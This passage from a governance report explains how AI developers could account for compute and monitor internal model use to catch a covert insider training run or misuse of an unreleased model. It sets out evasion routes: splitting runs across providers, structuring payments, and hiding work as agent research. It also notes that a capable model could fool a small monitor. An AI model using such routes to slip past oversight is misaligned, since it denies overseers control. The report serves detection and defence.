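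Earlier versions still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes this requirement. A central program combines the updates that have arrived once a minimum number of sites have reported, and the other sites catch up later. Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026). In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In separate tests on real models, its average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

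Google's aims include using spare chips wherever they are and mixing older chips with newer ones. An insider could want to do the same, so a developer should keep listing old chips in its inventory until it has sold or destroyed them.

These methods also weaken the case for dividing clusters into groups of 128 chips with slow links between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researchers who consider the value of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Such a layout would still make an insider's training run slower and more awkward, but it can no longer be relied on to prevent one.

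### What splitting a run still costs

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer trying to train secretly under a very strict treaty. No group of chips could have more processing power than 16 H100s, the groups communicated over 100-megabit internet connections, and the developer had two years.

In this model, exchanging updates less often wastes about 2–10% of the compute, and compressing them wastes about 1%. Most of the loss comes from copies of the AI model diverging as they learn from different data. The AI model must also fit in each group's limited memory, so at larger scales the developer trains a small model far more than is efficient. The last column of the table shows how much compute a well-planned training run in a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

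| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Efficiency compared with one cluster | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-planned run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 37% | $31 million | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Efficiency recovers in the last row because the developer splits each copy of the model across two groups of chips. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed legal threshold this way. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the cost would be about three times that of ordinary training. The exact figures at the top of the range are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated them from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

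An insider at a large developer would face a much smaller penalty, because the company's sites are big and well connected. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. At the illustrative developer, a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 105 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, or 9.8% of capacity instead of 6.5%. Splitting the run would hide it at each site but make it easier to find in the consolidated accounts.

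Four of the countermeasures Rahman considers stand out: a registry of chips that can verify their location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a rule requiring clusters to register if they exceed a threshold for either memory or processing power. The memory threshold would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%. Rahman also recommends financial and procurement investigations, since it is hard to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips unnoticed. He rejects caps on internet speed because they would place an extreme burden on everyone else, and he expects monitoring internet traffic to be ineffective.

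### How large distributed runs have become

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several sites, whereas in decentralised training many independent contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator.

Decentralised training runs are still tiny by frontier standards. Nous Research, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, described its Consilience 40B as the largest distributed pre-training run ever, by both parameters and data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) later reported training a larger model with about 20 groups of contributors, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and the model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko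 et al., 2026) describes a 40-day run on slower hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards that joined and left throughout. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 system.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
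| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

Even the Covenant run would have taken only about 340,000 chip-hours at the illustrative developer, or 0.03% of its capacity over 90 days. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

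Single companies have already trained frontier models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Epoch AI's earlier assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply that its training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, hundreds of times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible distributed run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 10 gigawatts of power.

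These company runs are the better guide to what an insider could do, since the insider may have access to the same sites and software. Because companies already train across several sites, doing so isn't suspicious in itself, and the accountants have to check whether all the parts belong to the same approved project.

Agora divides the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine holds only one. An auditor who inspected a single site might find a fragment that didn't match any model on the approved list. The developer should therefore log the parts of a divided model as well as the finished version.

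### The records an insider leaves outside the clusters

An insider who wants to keep a run out of the consolidated accounts has to use providers that the accountants don't know about. The insider has to open accounts with them, pay for chips, and move code, data and model updates between providers. These activities leave records elsewhere, which administrator rights on the developer's clusters don't let anyone change.

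At $2 per chip-hour, each of the five providers in the opening example would charge $28 million. If the insider alone could approve payments of up to $1 million, the run would require at least 140 payments. The accountants should therefore total payments by approver and by recipient over the whole year, much as banks do to find structured transactions.

Data transfer records can also help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a job. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes bill for it. At Covenant-72B's compression rate, each contributor's update would be about 2 gigabytes. Sending one every 21 minutes for 90 days would total about 12 terabytes, which might not stand out at a company that regularly moves large datasets. The destination is a better clue, especially if it is a cloud account that the finance department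 has never paid for. Kryś and colleagues warn that someone could probably mask the timing of the updates, so auditors shouldn't rely on finding transfers at regular intervals.

Rahman argues that a run spread over hundreds of locations needs many people to install and maintain the machines, any of whom could report it. This safeguard is weaker against an insider who rents from five cloud companies, because the companies' staff maintain the machines without knowing what the customer is doing. But someone at the developer still has to approve the contracts, and someone may notice the model being transferred out.

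### Combining records from competing providers

If the insider's accounts have no visible connection to the developer, only the providers may be able to link the parts of the job, and they would need a common way of identifying customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that shell companies could hide a customer's ultimate owner. It would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several, and suggests that providers share information to find customers who split purchases among them. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing the checks banks make on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on their owners. Only a few customers rent enough chips to justify such checks.

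Someone also has to combine the totals. Each provider could send a regulator or another trusted party a weekly statement giving a code for the customer, the chip-hours used and the amount of data sent to other providers. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of legal names to protect privacy. In the opening example, the trusted party would see five entries of 14 million chip-hours under one code and could ask the customer to explain them. If the insider had used five unconnected shell companies, the entries would appear under five codes, linked only by the data transfers.

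The providers shouldn't see one another's statements. A list of customers and how many chips each one rents would be valuable to a competing cloud company, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that sharing such details could raise antitrust problems. The trusted party would therefore have to keep the figures secret and report only the cases that need investigation.

Such a system isn't ready. Seferis and Fist say record sharing is only partly implemented and that the main obstacles are political and legal. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads was too slow to deal with the risk. Most of the technical parts exist, but competing companies in several countries would have to agree on what to report and whom to trust with the reports.

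A single developer can do much of this now, even if its providers don't cooperate with one another. The providers only need to add data transfers to the usage statements they send to the developer's auditor. The auditor can then add up the chip-hours and look for exchanges between jobs without showing any provider a competitor's figures. This would find a run split among the developer's own accounts, including any that an insider opened in its name, but not one that an outside backer had paid for.

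## Why misuse by running an existing model hardly shows in compute totals

An insider who can already use a finished model does not need to train one. Some staff have access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, or to models that the company hasn't released yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. During that time, an employee with access could have used the model for a private project just by sending it requests.

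Suppose an insider at the illustrative developer runs an unreleased model on 72 H100s (nine eight-chip servers) for the whole 90 days. This takes about 156,000 chip-hours, or 0.014% of capacity. The estimate of idle time could be off by 22 million chip-hours, 140 times as much. Even if better meters cut that error to a hundredth of its size, it would still be larger than the insider's use.

How many copies of a model 72 chips can run depends on the model's size and on how much text each copy has to keep in memory. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. If the model uses 200 billion parameters per token, an H100 at 10% utilisation can generate about 250 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, that averages five copies per chip, or 360 on the nine servers. Because the copies can run day and night, together they can run for as many hours a week as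 1,500 people work in 40-hour weeks.

### Two consequential tasks and what they cost

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. An attack on a real company might cost much more, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

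Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a larger project. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a US digital signature standard candidate that had survived two years of expert review. This took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers and then published the weakness, but an insider who kept such a result secret would have used the same amount of compute.

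At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $100,000 pays for about 33,000 chip-hours, or 0.003% of the illustrative developer's capacity over 90 days. The $3 rate is higher than the $2 rent assumed earlier because the price of using a model also covers other costs. The median run against AISI's network comes to 56 chip-hours. At these rates, the insider could use the 72 chips to carry out about 2,800 such runs in a quarter, or four projects the size of the HAWK one.

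Usage prices are only a rough guide to compute. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for attempts at another simulated attack, using 100 million tokens each: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Differences in compute per token seem unlikely to explain a 70-fold difference in price.

Anthropic's post allows another check. A second cryptographic result also cost about $100,000, and Claude wrote one billion tokens while working on it. At 250 tokens a second per chip, writing them would take about 1,100 chip-hours, a thirtieth of what the price suggests. Reading tokens would add to this, and Mythos Preview may be much larger than the model assumed here. But even if the HAWK project used ten times the compute its price suggests, it would take only 0.03% of capacity.

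### When a secret workforce would appear

Some covert uses of a finished model would be large enough to detect in compute totals. For example, the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues fear, in which AI labour replaces human supporters, might take far more than 360 copies of the model.

The table shows how likely the company-wide account is to reveal such a workforce if the insider keeps it out of the job log. It assumes a standard error of 1% and the most sensitive of the alarm levels described earlier.

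| Unlogged use at the example developer, 90 days (illustrative) | Chip-hours | Share of capacity | Copies at five per chip | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 72 chips | 156,000 | 0.014% | 360 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 chips | 2.2 million | 0.2% | 5,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 chips | 21.6 million | 2% | 50,000 | 64% |
| 16,700 chips | 36 million | 3.3% | 83,500 | 95% |

Detection becomes reliable at about 16,700 chips, which could run more than 80,000 copies of the model. If the model were larger, or each copy had to keep long documents in memory, a chip might support only one copy. Detection would then become reliable at about 17,000 copies.

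Accounting for each cluster separately would make smaller workforces detectable. If the same 1% error applied to the illustrative developer's 50,000 chips, accountants could reliably detect secret use of about 1,650 chips or more, enough to run about 8,000 copies at five per chip. Someone using only 72 chips would still go unnoticed.

An insider who needs results quickly is easier to detect. Suppose someone runs the model on 100 problems at once, each as demanding as the HAWK project, and wants all the answers within 60 hours. This would take 3.3 million chip-hours on about 56,000 chips. Other teams would probably notice their own jobs waiting. The work would also use 4% of that week's capacity, about five times the typical random error in a weekly account. The same work spread over the quarter would need only about 1,500 chips and use 0.3% of the quarter's capacity.

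### How a large workforce could pass as research

If an insider sends requests through the company's normal service, the log records the work as internal inference, so the unexplained remainder doesn't grow. Detection then depends on whether the extra use looks unusual compared with everyone else's.

Misuse that involves running an existing model may not stand out in compute totals at a company that automates its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By OpenAI's measurements, its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, so an agent that works through the weekend on a hard technical problem is doing what the company built it to do.

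Normal use is also growing very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay. Suppose normal use of coding agents at the illustrative developer doubles every month and totals 88 million chip-hours in a quarter. It would grow from about 13 million chip-hours in the first month to 50 million in the third. A secret workforce of 80,000 copies would add about 12 million chip-hours a month. To someone looking only at the total in the third month, this addition would look like the expected growth arriving nine days early.

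Totals for each person are more useful, but misuse can be hard to see in them too. If 2,000 employees shared those 88 million chip-hours, each would use 44,000 on average, which is more than the HAWK project used. The insider with 72 chips would use three and a half times the average. That would be normal for a researcher who runs many agents but very unusual for someone in finance.

The developer can make misuse easier to detect in internal inference by using the log's model and project fields to divide the total into smaller ones. If only 40 people may use a new, unreleased model and each uses the average amount, their combined use is under 1.8 million chip-hours a quarter. The insider's 156,000 chip-hours would increase that total by about 9%.

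### Access and usage records

A task of 56 chip-hours is too small to show up in any compute total, so the developer has to look at who used which model and what they asked it to do.

Detecting this kind of misuse requires a record of everyone who can use each model version, when they got access, and who approved it. Delaney and colleagues suggest counting staff separately by type of access: sending requests, fine-tuning the model, and reading its weights (the numbers that make it up). They include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily forget.

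Access to weights deserves the closest attention. Someone who can read the weights might load them on a few machines outside the normal service, leaving no transcript. Someone who copies them out of the company could run them on 72 rented chips for 90 days for about $310,000, at $2 per chip-hour, and none of this would appear in the developer's compute accounts. Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

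Logs of prompts and outputs can show how someone used a model. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on concerning patterns. The essay is mainly about models that deceive their developers, but the same logs would help to catch people who misuse a model. Instructions to an AI agent take a form that the company can store, unlike an unrecorded conversation between human conspirators. Chan and colleagues similarly expect AI systems' research to be easier to audit than human research because the systems generate extensive logs.

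Reading the logs won't always show whether someone misused the model. An insider can divide a plan into requests that each look harmless, or describe an attack as a security test. The HAWK transcripts would presumably look much the same whether the researcher meant to warn the designers or exploit the weakness. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the work was part of an approved project and what happened to the results.

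Use of a model without safeguards should trigger an alert immediately. An ordinary model may refuse to help with an attack, so an insider has good reason to seek a version that won't. Such versions also have legitimate uses. Delaney and colleagues mention that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much it helped people with virology protocols. But relatively few employees should need one, and the developer can check each session against a schedule of approved tests.

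The alert should go quickly to someone outside the user's team. The fastest run against AISI's network would have taken less than a working day, so a weekly review would come too late to stop a similar one. Delaney and colleagues also list limiting the rate of use and requiring several people to authorise sensitive operations. A limit of 1,000 chip-hours a week per person would stretch a project the size of HAWK to about eight months, but it would not prevent a task that takes 56 chip-hours. For small tasks, requiring a second person's approval is more useful.

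Someone should regularly compare each person's use with their role. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting whether a developer looks for unusual patterns in its logs. When normal use doubles every month, a comparison with last quarter would flag nearly everyone, so it is better to compare people with colleagues who did the same job in the same week. The reviewer should check what people used the model for as well as how much they used it. Asking a model to break into a test network is part of a security engineer's job, but a recruiter who did so would need to explain why. This check is weakest for a chief executive, who can claim that almost any subject is part of the job, so the reviewer also has to ask which project the work was for.

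### Privacy, legal exposure and cost

Employees may reasonably object to their employer keeping everything they type. Chan and colleagues write that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. A sizable covert project would probably rely on agents, so as a compromise the developer could keep complete records of what agents do and have software scan employees' ordinary chats, with a person reading only the ones it flags. It could also give employees a public model for personal questions, on a separate service with no access to company systems or unreleased models.

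This only partly answers the objection. The software will sometimes flag an innocent chat, and managers could still misuse the transcripts. The developer should also log every search of the transcripts and send that log to someone the managers don't control. Local law may limit the scheme further. Delaney and colleagues say even the number of employees flagged as possible risks should be reported only as far as employment and privacy law allows.

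A company's lawyers might also worry that a court could order it to hand over transcripts, which can contain legal advice, customers' data and careless remarks. If the transcripts contained evidence of a crime that nobody had followed up, the company could look negligent. It can reduce these risks by storing the legal department's transcripts separately, deleting others after a fixed period unless an investigation needs them, and setting a deadline for dealing with each alert. Deleting transcripts sooner lowers the legal risk but makes a slow plot harder to reconstruct, so a year seems a better period than a month. Having no logs is also risky, because the company would struggle to show that one employee had acted alone.

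The cost of storing the coding agents' text looks modest compared with the cost of the chips. At 250 tokens a second per chip, the agents' 88 million chip-hours would produce about 79 trillion tokens in a quarter. At four bytes per token, that is about 320 terabytes, roughly what one large training job writes in a week if it saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour. The files and messages the agents read could add several times as much.

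Detecting misuse also requires reading the logs. A monitoring model a tenth the size of the main one would need a tenth of the computation per token. Reading also uses chips more efficiently than writing, because a chip can process many tokens at once when reading. If utilisation is 40% for reading and 10% for writing, checking all 79 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 0.2% of the illustrative developer's capacity. If the tokens came from sessions of a million tokens each, and the monitor flagged one session in 10,000, people would have to review 7,900 sessions each quarter. At half an hour per session, that would take about eight full-time reviewers.

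A more capable model might easily fool the small monitor, especially if an insider had asked the model to disguise its work. A larger monitor would use more compute, but even one the same size as the main model would take only about 2% of capacity. The developer could save most of that by using the larger monitor only for unreleased models and those without safeguards.

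## Reporting to the board and outside auditors

An alert about a secret workload is useful only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Managers can't fill that role when the suspect is the chief executive, so the records must also go to people the chief executive doesn't control.

### Who should receive which record

A developer can send its compute accounts to management, an internal audit team, a committee of the board or an outside auditor. The table gives a rough judgement of each recipient for cases where the chief executive may be involved.

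| Recipient | Access to records | Technical skill | Independence from the chief executive | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Complete | High | None | Can stop jobs and dismiss staff at once |
| Internal audit team | Complete, if the board insists on it | Good on controls, weaker on AI | Partial, since the company pays its staff | Can investigate and report |
| Board committee | Summaries, and anything it asks for | Usually low | Good, if no executives sit on it | Can freeze a project or recommend dismissing the chief executive |
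| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | Better, unless management can end the contract | Can refuse to approve the accounts |

Directors might not recognise a secret training run in a list of scaling experiments. Outside auditors might, but they can't order anyone to stop it. The developer therefore needs to report to both, and should give each different records.

Management should get the weekly project totals and the exceptions that concern ordinary staff, since most of these will be mistakes that a manager can correct. The internal audit team needs the job records, the register of approved projects, the suppliers' usage statements and the power readings. The outside auditor should receive the statements and readings directly from the suppliers and be able to open any job record. The committee needs a short summary and the right to see any of the evidence it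 is based on.

If an exception involves an executive or a job an executive approved, the internal auditors should report it directly to the committee's chair and the outside auditor. Telling management first would give the suspect time to backdate an approval or delete a model.

A board can have less power over a chief executive in practice than it has on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had given the public very little evidence for their decision. A dismissal based on a dated record of an unapproved training run would be easier to defend to staff and investors than one based on a general loss of confidence. A chief executive who controls most of the shareholders' votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can also replace the directors. At such a company, the outside auditor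 needs the right to report to someone beyond the board.

### Setting up an internal audit team

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work, and report to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapt the profession's standards to AI developers, drawing on cases from other industries rather than on experience at an AI company. They saw little evidence that existing checks covered a developer's governance as a whole, rather than particular models or security certifications.

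Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of systems such as logging and access controls cost less because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Governance audits cost the least.

Compute accounting is mostly a systems audit, but the project register is part of governance, and an auditor who checked only the register could be badly misled. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. The illustrative developer could likewise keep a perfect register while someone used the 1,250 nodes that had never run a scheduled job.

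The developer also has to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and don't need to send secret data elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt a company's audit of itself. Auditors who come from the technical teams may also have to check controls they designed, unless they wait for a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent. But it knows the company less well, needs access to sensitive data, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or software.

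Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive, employed by the company, run the audits and bring in outside specialists. A company can change the mix of in-house and outside work as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for instance, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

Under this arrangement, the company could restrict its most sensitive material to the internal auditors, or to the chief audit executive alone, and have the specialists rely on validated answers. This protects the models but weakens the check on a chief executive, who might then have to deceive or pressure only one person. That restriction is largely unnecessary for compute accounts, because invoices, power readings and job logs don't contain model weights. The outside specialists could read them at the company's offices without taking copies.

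Annual audits are the usual standard for high-risk areas. Quarterly audits are rare, since a formal audit often takes several weeks and a lot of the audited team's time. For emergencies, some auditors offer a "rapid assurance" review that takes six to eight weeks. At the illustrative developer, a secret 10²⁶ FLOP run on 50,000 chips takes 58 days, so even a rapid review that began on the same day would end at about the same time as the run. An annual audit could come ten months after the model was finished.

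The developer therefore needs what Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing, in which software checks the controls all the time. This also saves staff from answering repeated requests for documents. But the developer has to pay engineers to build and maintain the software, find auditors with unusual technical skills, and protect another large store of sensitive data. Someone also has to audit the auditing software, which could lead to an endless series of checks. In practice, the outside auditor can test the software by occasionally starting a harmless unapproved job, without warning the infrastructure team, and seeing whether an alert arrives.

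What auditors can conclude depends on how much they are allowed to see. Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires a minimum amount of evidence, from "limited assurance", which they can give with less. An auditor can confirm from policies and organisation charts that a rule exists, but needs interviews, incident records and logs to learn whether anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite audits connected with Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

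Secure rooms, tiers of access and time limits could let auditors see sensitive material safely. OpenAI used a version of this approach when it gave Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance and explain why. When the suspect is the chief executive, the refusal may be the most important finding, so the auditors should tell the committee the same day.

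### What the board should read

Directors won't read 7.2 million hourly job records, but a two-page report is enough if it covers the same six items every time, so that they can easily spot changes. The illustrative developer's report might contain the following entries.

| Item | Example developer, 90 days (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,080 million chip-hours, from inventories and suppliers' statements |
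| Allocation by purpose | Customers 19.0%, next public model 23.5%, coding agents 8.1%, other approved projects 35.7%, no valid approval 0.6%, idle 10.2%, unexplained 2.8% |
| Largest projects | Next public model: 254 million, budget 260 million. Coding agents: 88 million, budget 60 million |
| Unexplained remainder | 30 million, above the alarm level of 22 million |
| Exceptions and outcomes | Unscheduled nodes, 21.6 million: open, awaiting power readings. Job under an expired project number, 7 million: open, auditors examining the finished model. Coding agents over budget, 28 million: closed, auditors traced the excess to approved models |
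| Changes to the rules | Idle allowance for new racks raised from 15% to 20%, at the request of the head of infrastructure. Under the old rule, the remainder would be 1.6 million higher |

The report should list each closed exception with the name of the person who closed it and the evidence for closing it. Open exceptions should stay in the report until someone resolves them, because a chief executive could otherwise wait for a difficult question to drop off the agenda.

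A powerful insider may find it simpler to change a rule than to falsify a record, so the changes to the rules deserve attention even though they are easy to skip. Suppose the illustrative developer raised the threshold for reviewing research jobs from 100,000 to 1 million chip-hours. Someone could then split a 10²⁵ FLOP run into eight unreviewed jobs instead of about 70. The change might have a good reason, such as a shortage of reviewers, and nobody would have to lie about it. The report should name whoever asked for each change and show the period's figures recalculated under the old rule.

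The committee should receive the report before management can edit it. Managers will often have a reasonable explanation for an exception, which they can add in a separate note.

The internal auditors should tell the committee's chair within a day, without waiting for the next meeting, if a large job produces a model that isn't on the approved list, if an executive overrides a control, or if anyone tries to stop a supplier from sending its usage statements. The chair should be able to freeze the job while the auditors are still investigating.

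### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that its requests for chips were repeatedly refused. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned that month and written that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

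Outsiders had no record that could settle the matter, since OpenAI hadn't published its total compute or the team's share, and Fortune's sources said there was no clear way of calculating the 20%. The size of the pledge depends on how its wording is read, and Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 gives a rough idea of the difference. A fifth of that is about 20,600 chips. If the team was to have them for all four years, they would have been only 1.2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet by the end of 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years, the team would have averaged about 5,000 chips.

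A quarterly report with a line for the Superalignment team's compute would have exposed a large shortfall within months. It couldn't have forced OpenAI to provide the chips, but the board, the staff and the public would have had a reported figure to argue over instead of anonymous employees' recollections.

### Publication and audit under VCAD

The VCAD proposal would give outsiders such a number regularly, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would include the allocation, the chip-conversion ratios and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would also have the developer explain how it made and audited the estimate, and state possible mistakes and an error rate. The developer would also describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

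A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure, ideally with government support in Lifland's view. Besides checking the published percentages, the auditor would have the harder task of looking for hidden compute, which those percentages would omit.

Publishing compute accounts would achieve little by itself. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 AI model creators and judged that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released alongside. The study was a small proof of concept that used its own scoring system, and the claims were about models rather than compute. But a published breakdown of chip-hours would be at least as hard to check, because the evidence is in invoices and job logs that readers would not see.

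The 30 descriptions would be a good test of the categories they cover, provided someone noticed when a description was false. If 10% of the compute outside capabilities research belonged to misdescribed projects, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If the figure were 1%, the chance would be 26% for one report and 84% over six.

For an insider check, the developer could draw a second sample from capabilities research and show it only to the committee and the auditor. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly over the quarter, would be about a tenth of the illustrative developer's capabilities research, so each fortnightly sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including it. Because a project's owner could lie about it, the auditor should write the description from the job records and then ask the team whether it recognises the project.

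Dean and Larsen want developers to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. Developers would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. Dean and Larsen say three risks would remain: deception by executives, conspiracies unknown to the leadership, and staff making the reported numbers look better without meaning to deceive.

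Legal liability is a weak deterrent for a chief executive who expects a secret model to bring enough power to escape the courts, so other officers' signatures matter more than the chief executive's own. The finance chief could certify the list of suppliers, the head of infrastructure could certify the capacity and idle time, and the chief audit executive could certify the exceptions. Each would risk prosecution by signing a false statement to hide the chief executive's project, and any of them could refuse to sign.

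Fortnightly publication would also reveal commercially sensitive totals to competitors. Since reporting to the board wouldn't expose them, a developer could start by giving its committee and auditor full accounts every fortnight and publishing less often.

### What developers disclose now

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish a regular breakdown of its compute or to have an outside auditor check one. None appears to have said publicly whether it would adopt VCAD, which was then less than a month old. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but this describes individual models and can't be used to check how the company divides its chips.

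Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" and having them publish their evidence and conclusions.

The first large exercise of this kind included some compute records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

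METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An evaluator could answer that question well without checking whether Anthropic's records accounted for all its chips, and so could miss an unrecorded cluster. Still, a company that lets outsiders study its training compute for eleven weeks could also let an auditor reconcile that compute with its records.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

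### Disputes over auditors' independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

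Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before determined their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

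METR, which had worked with Anthropic before, says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

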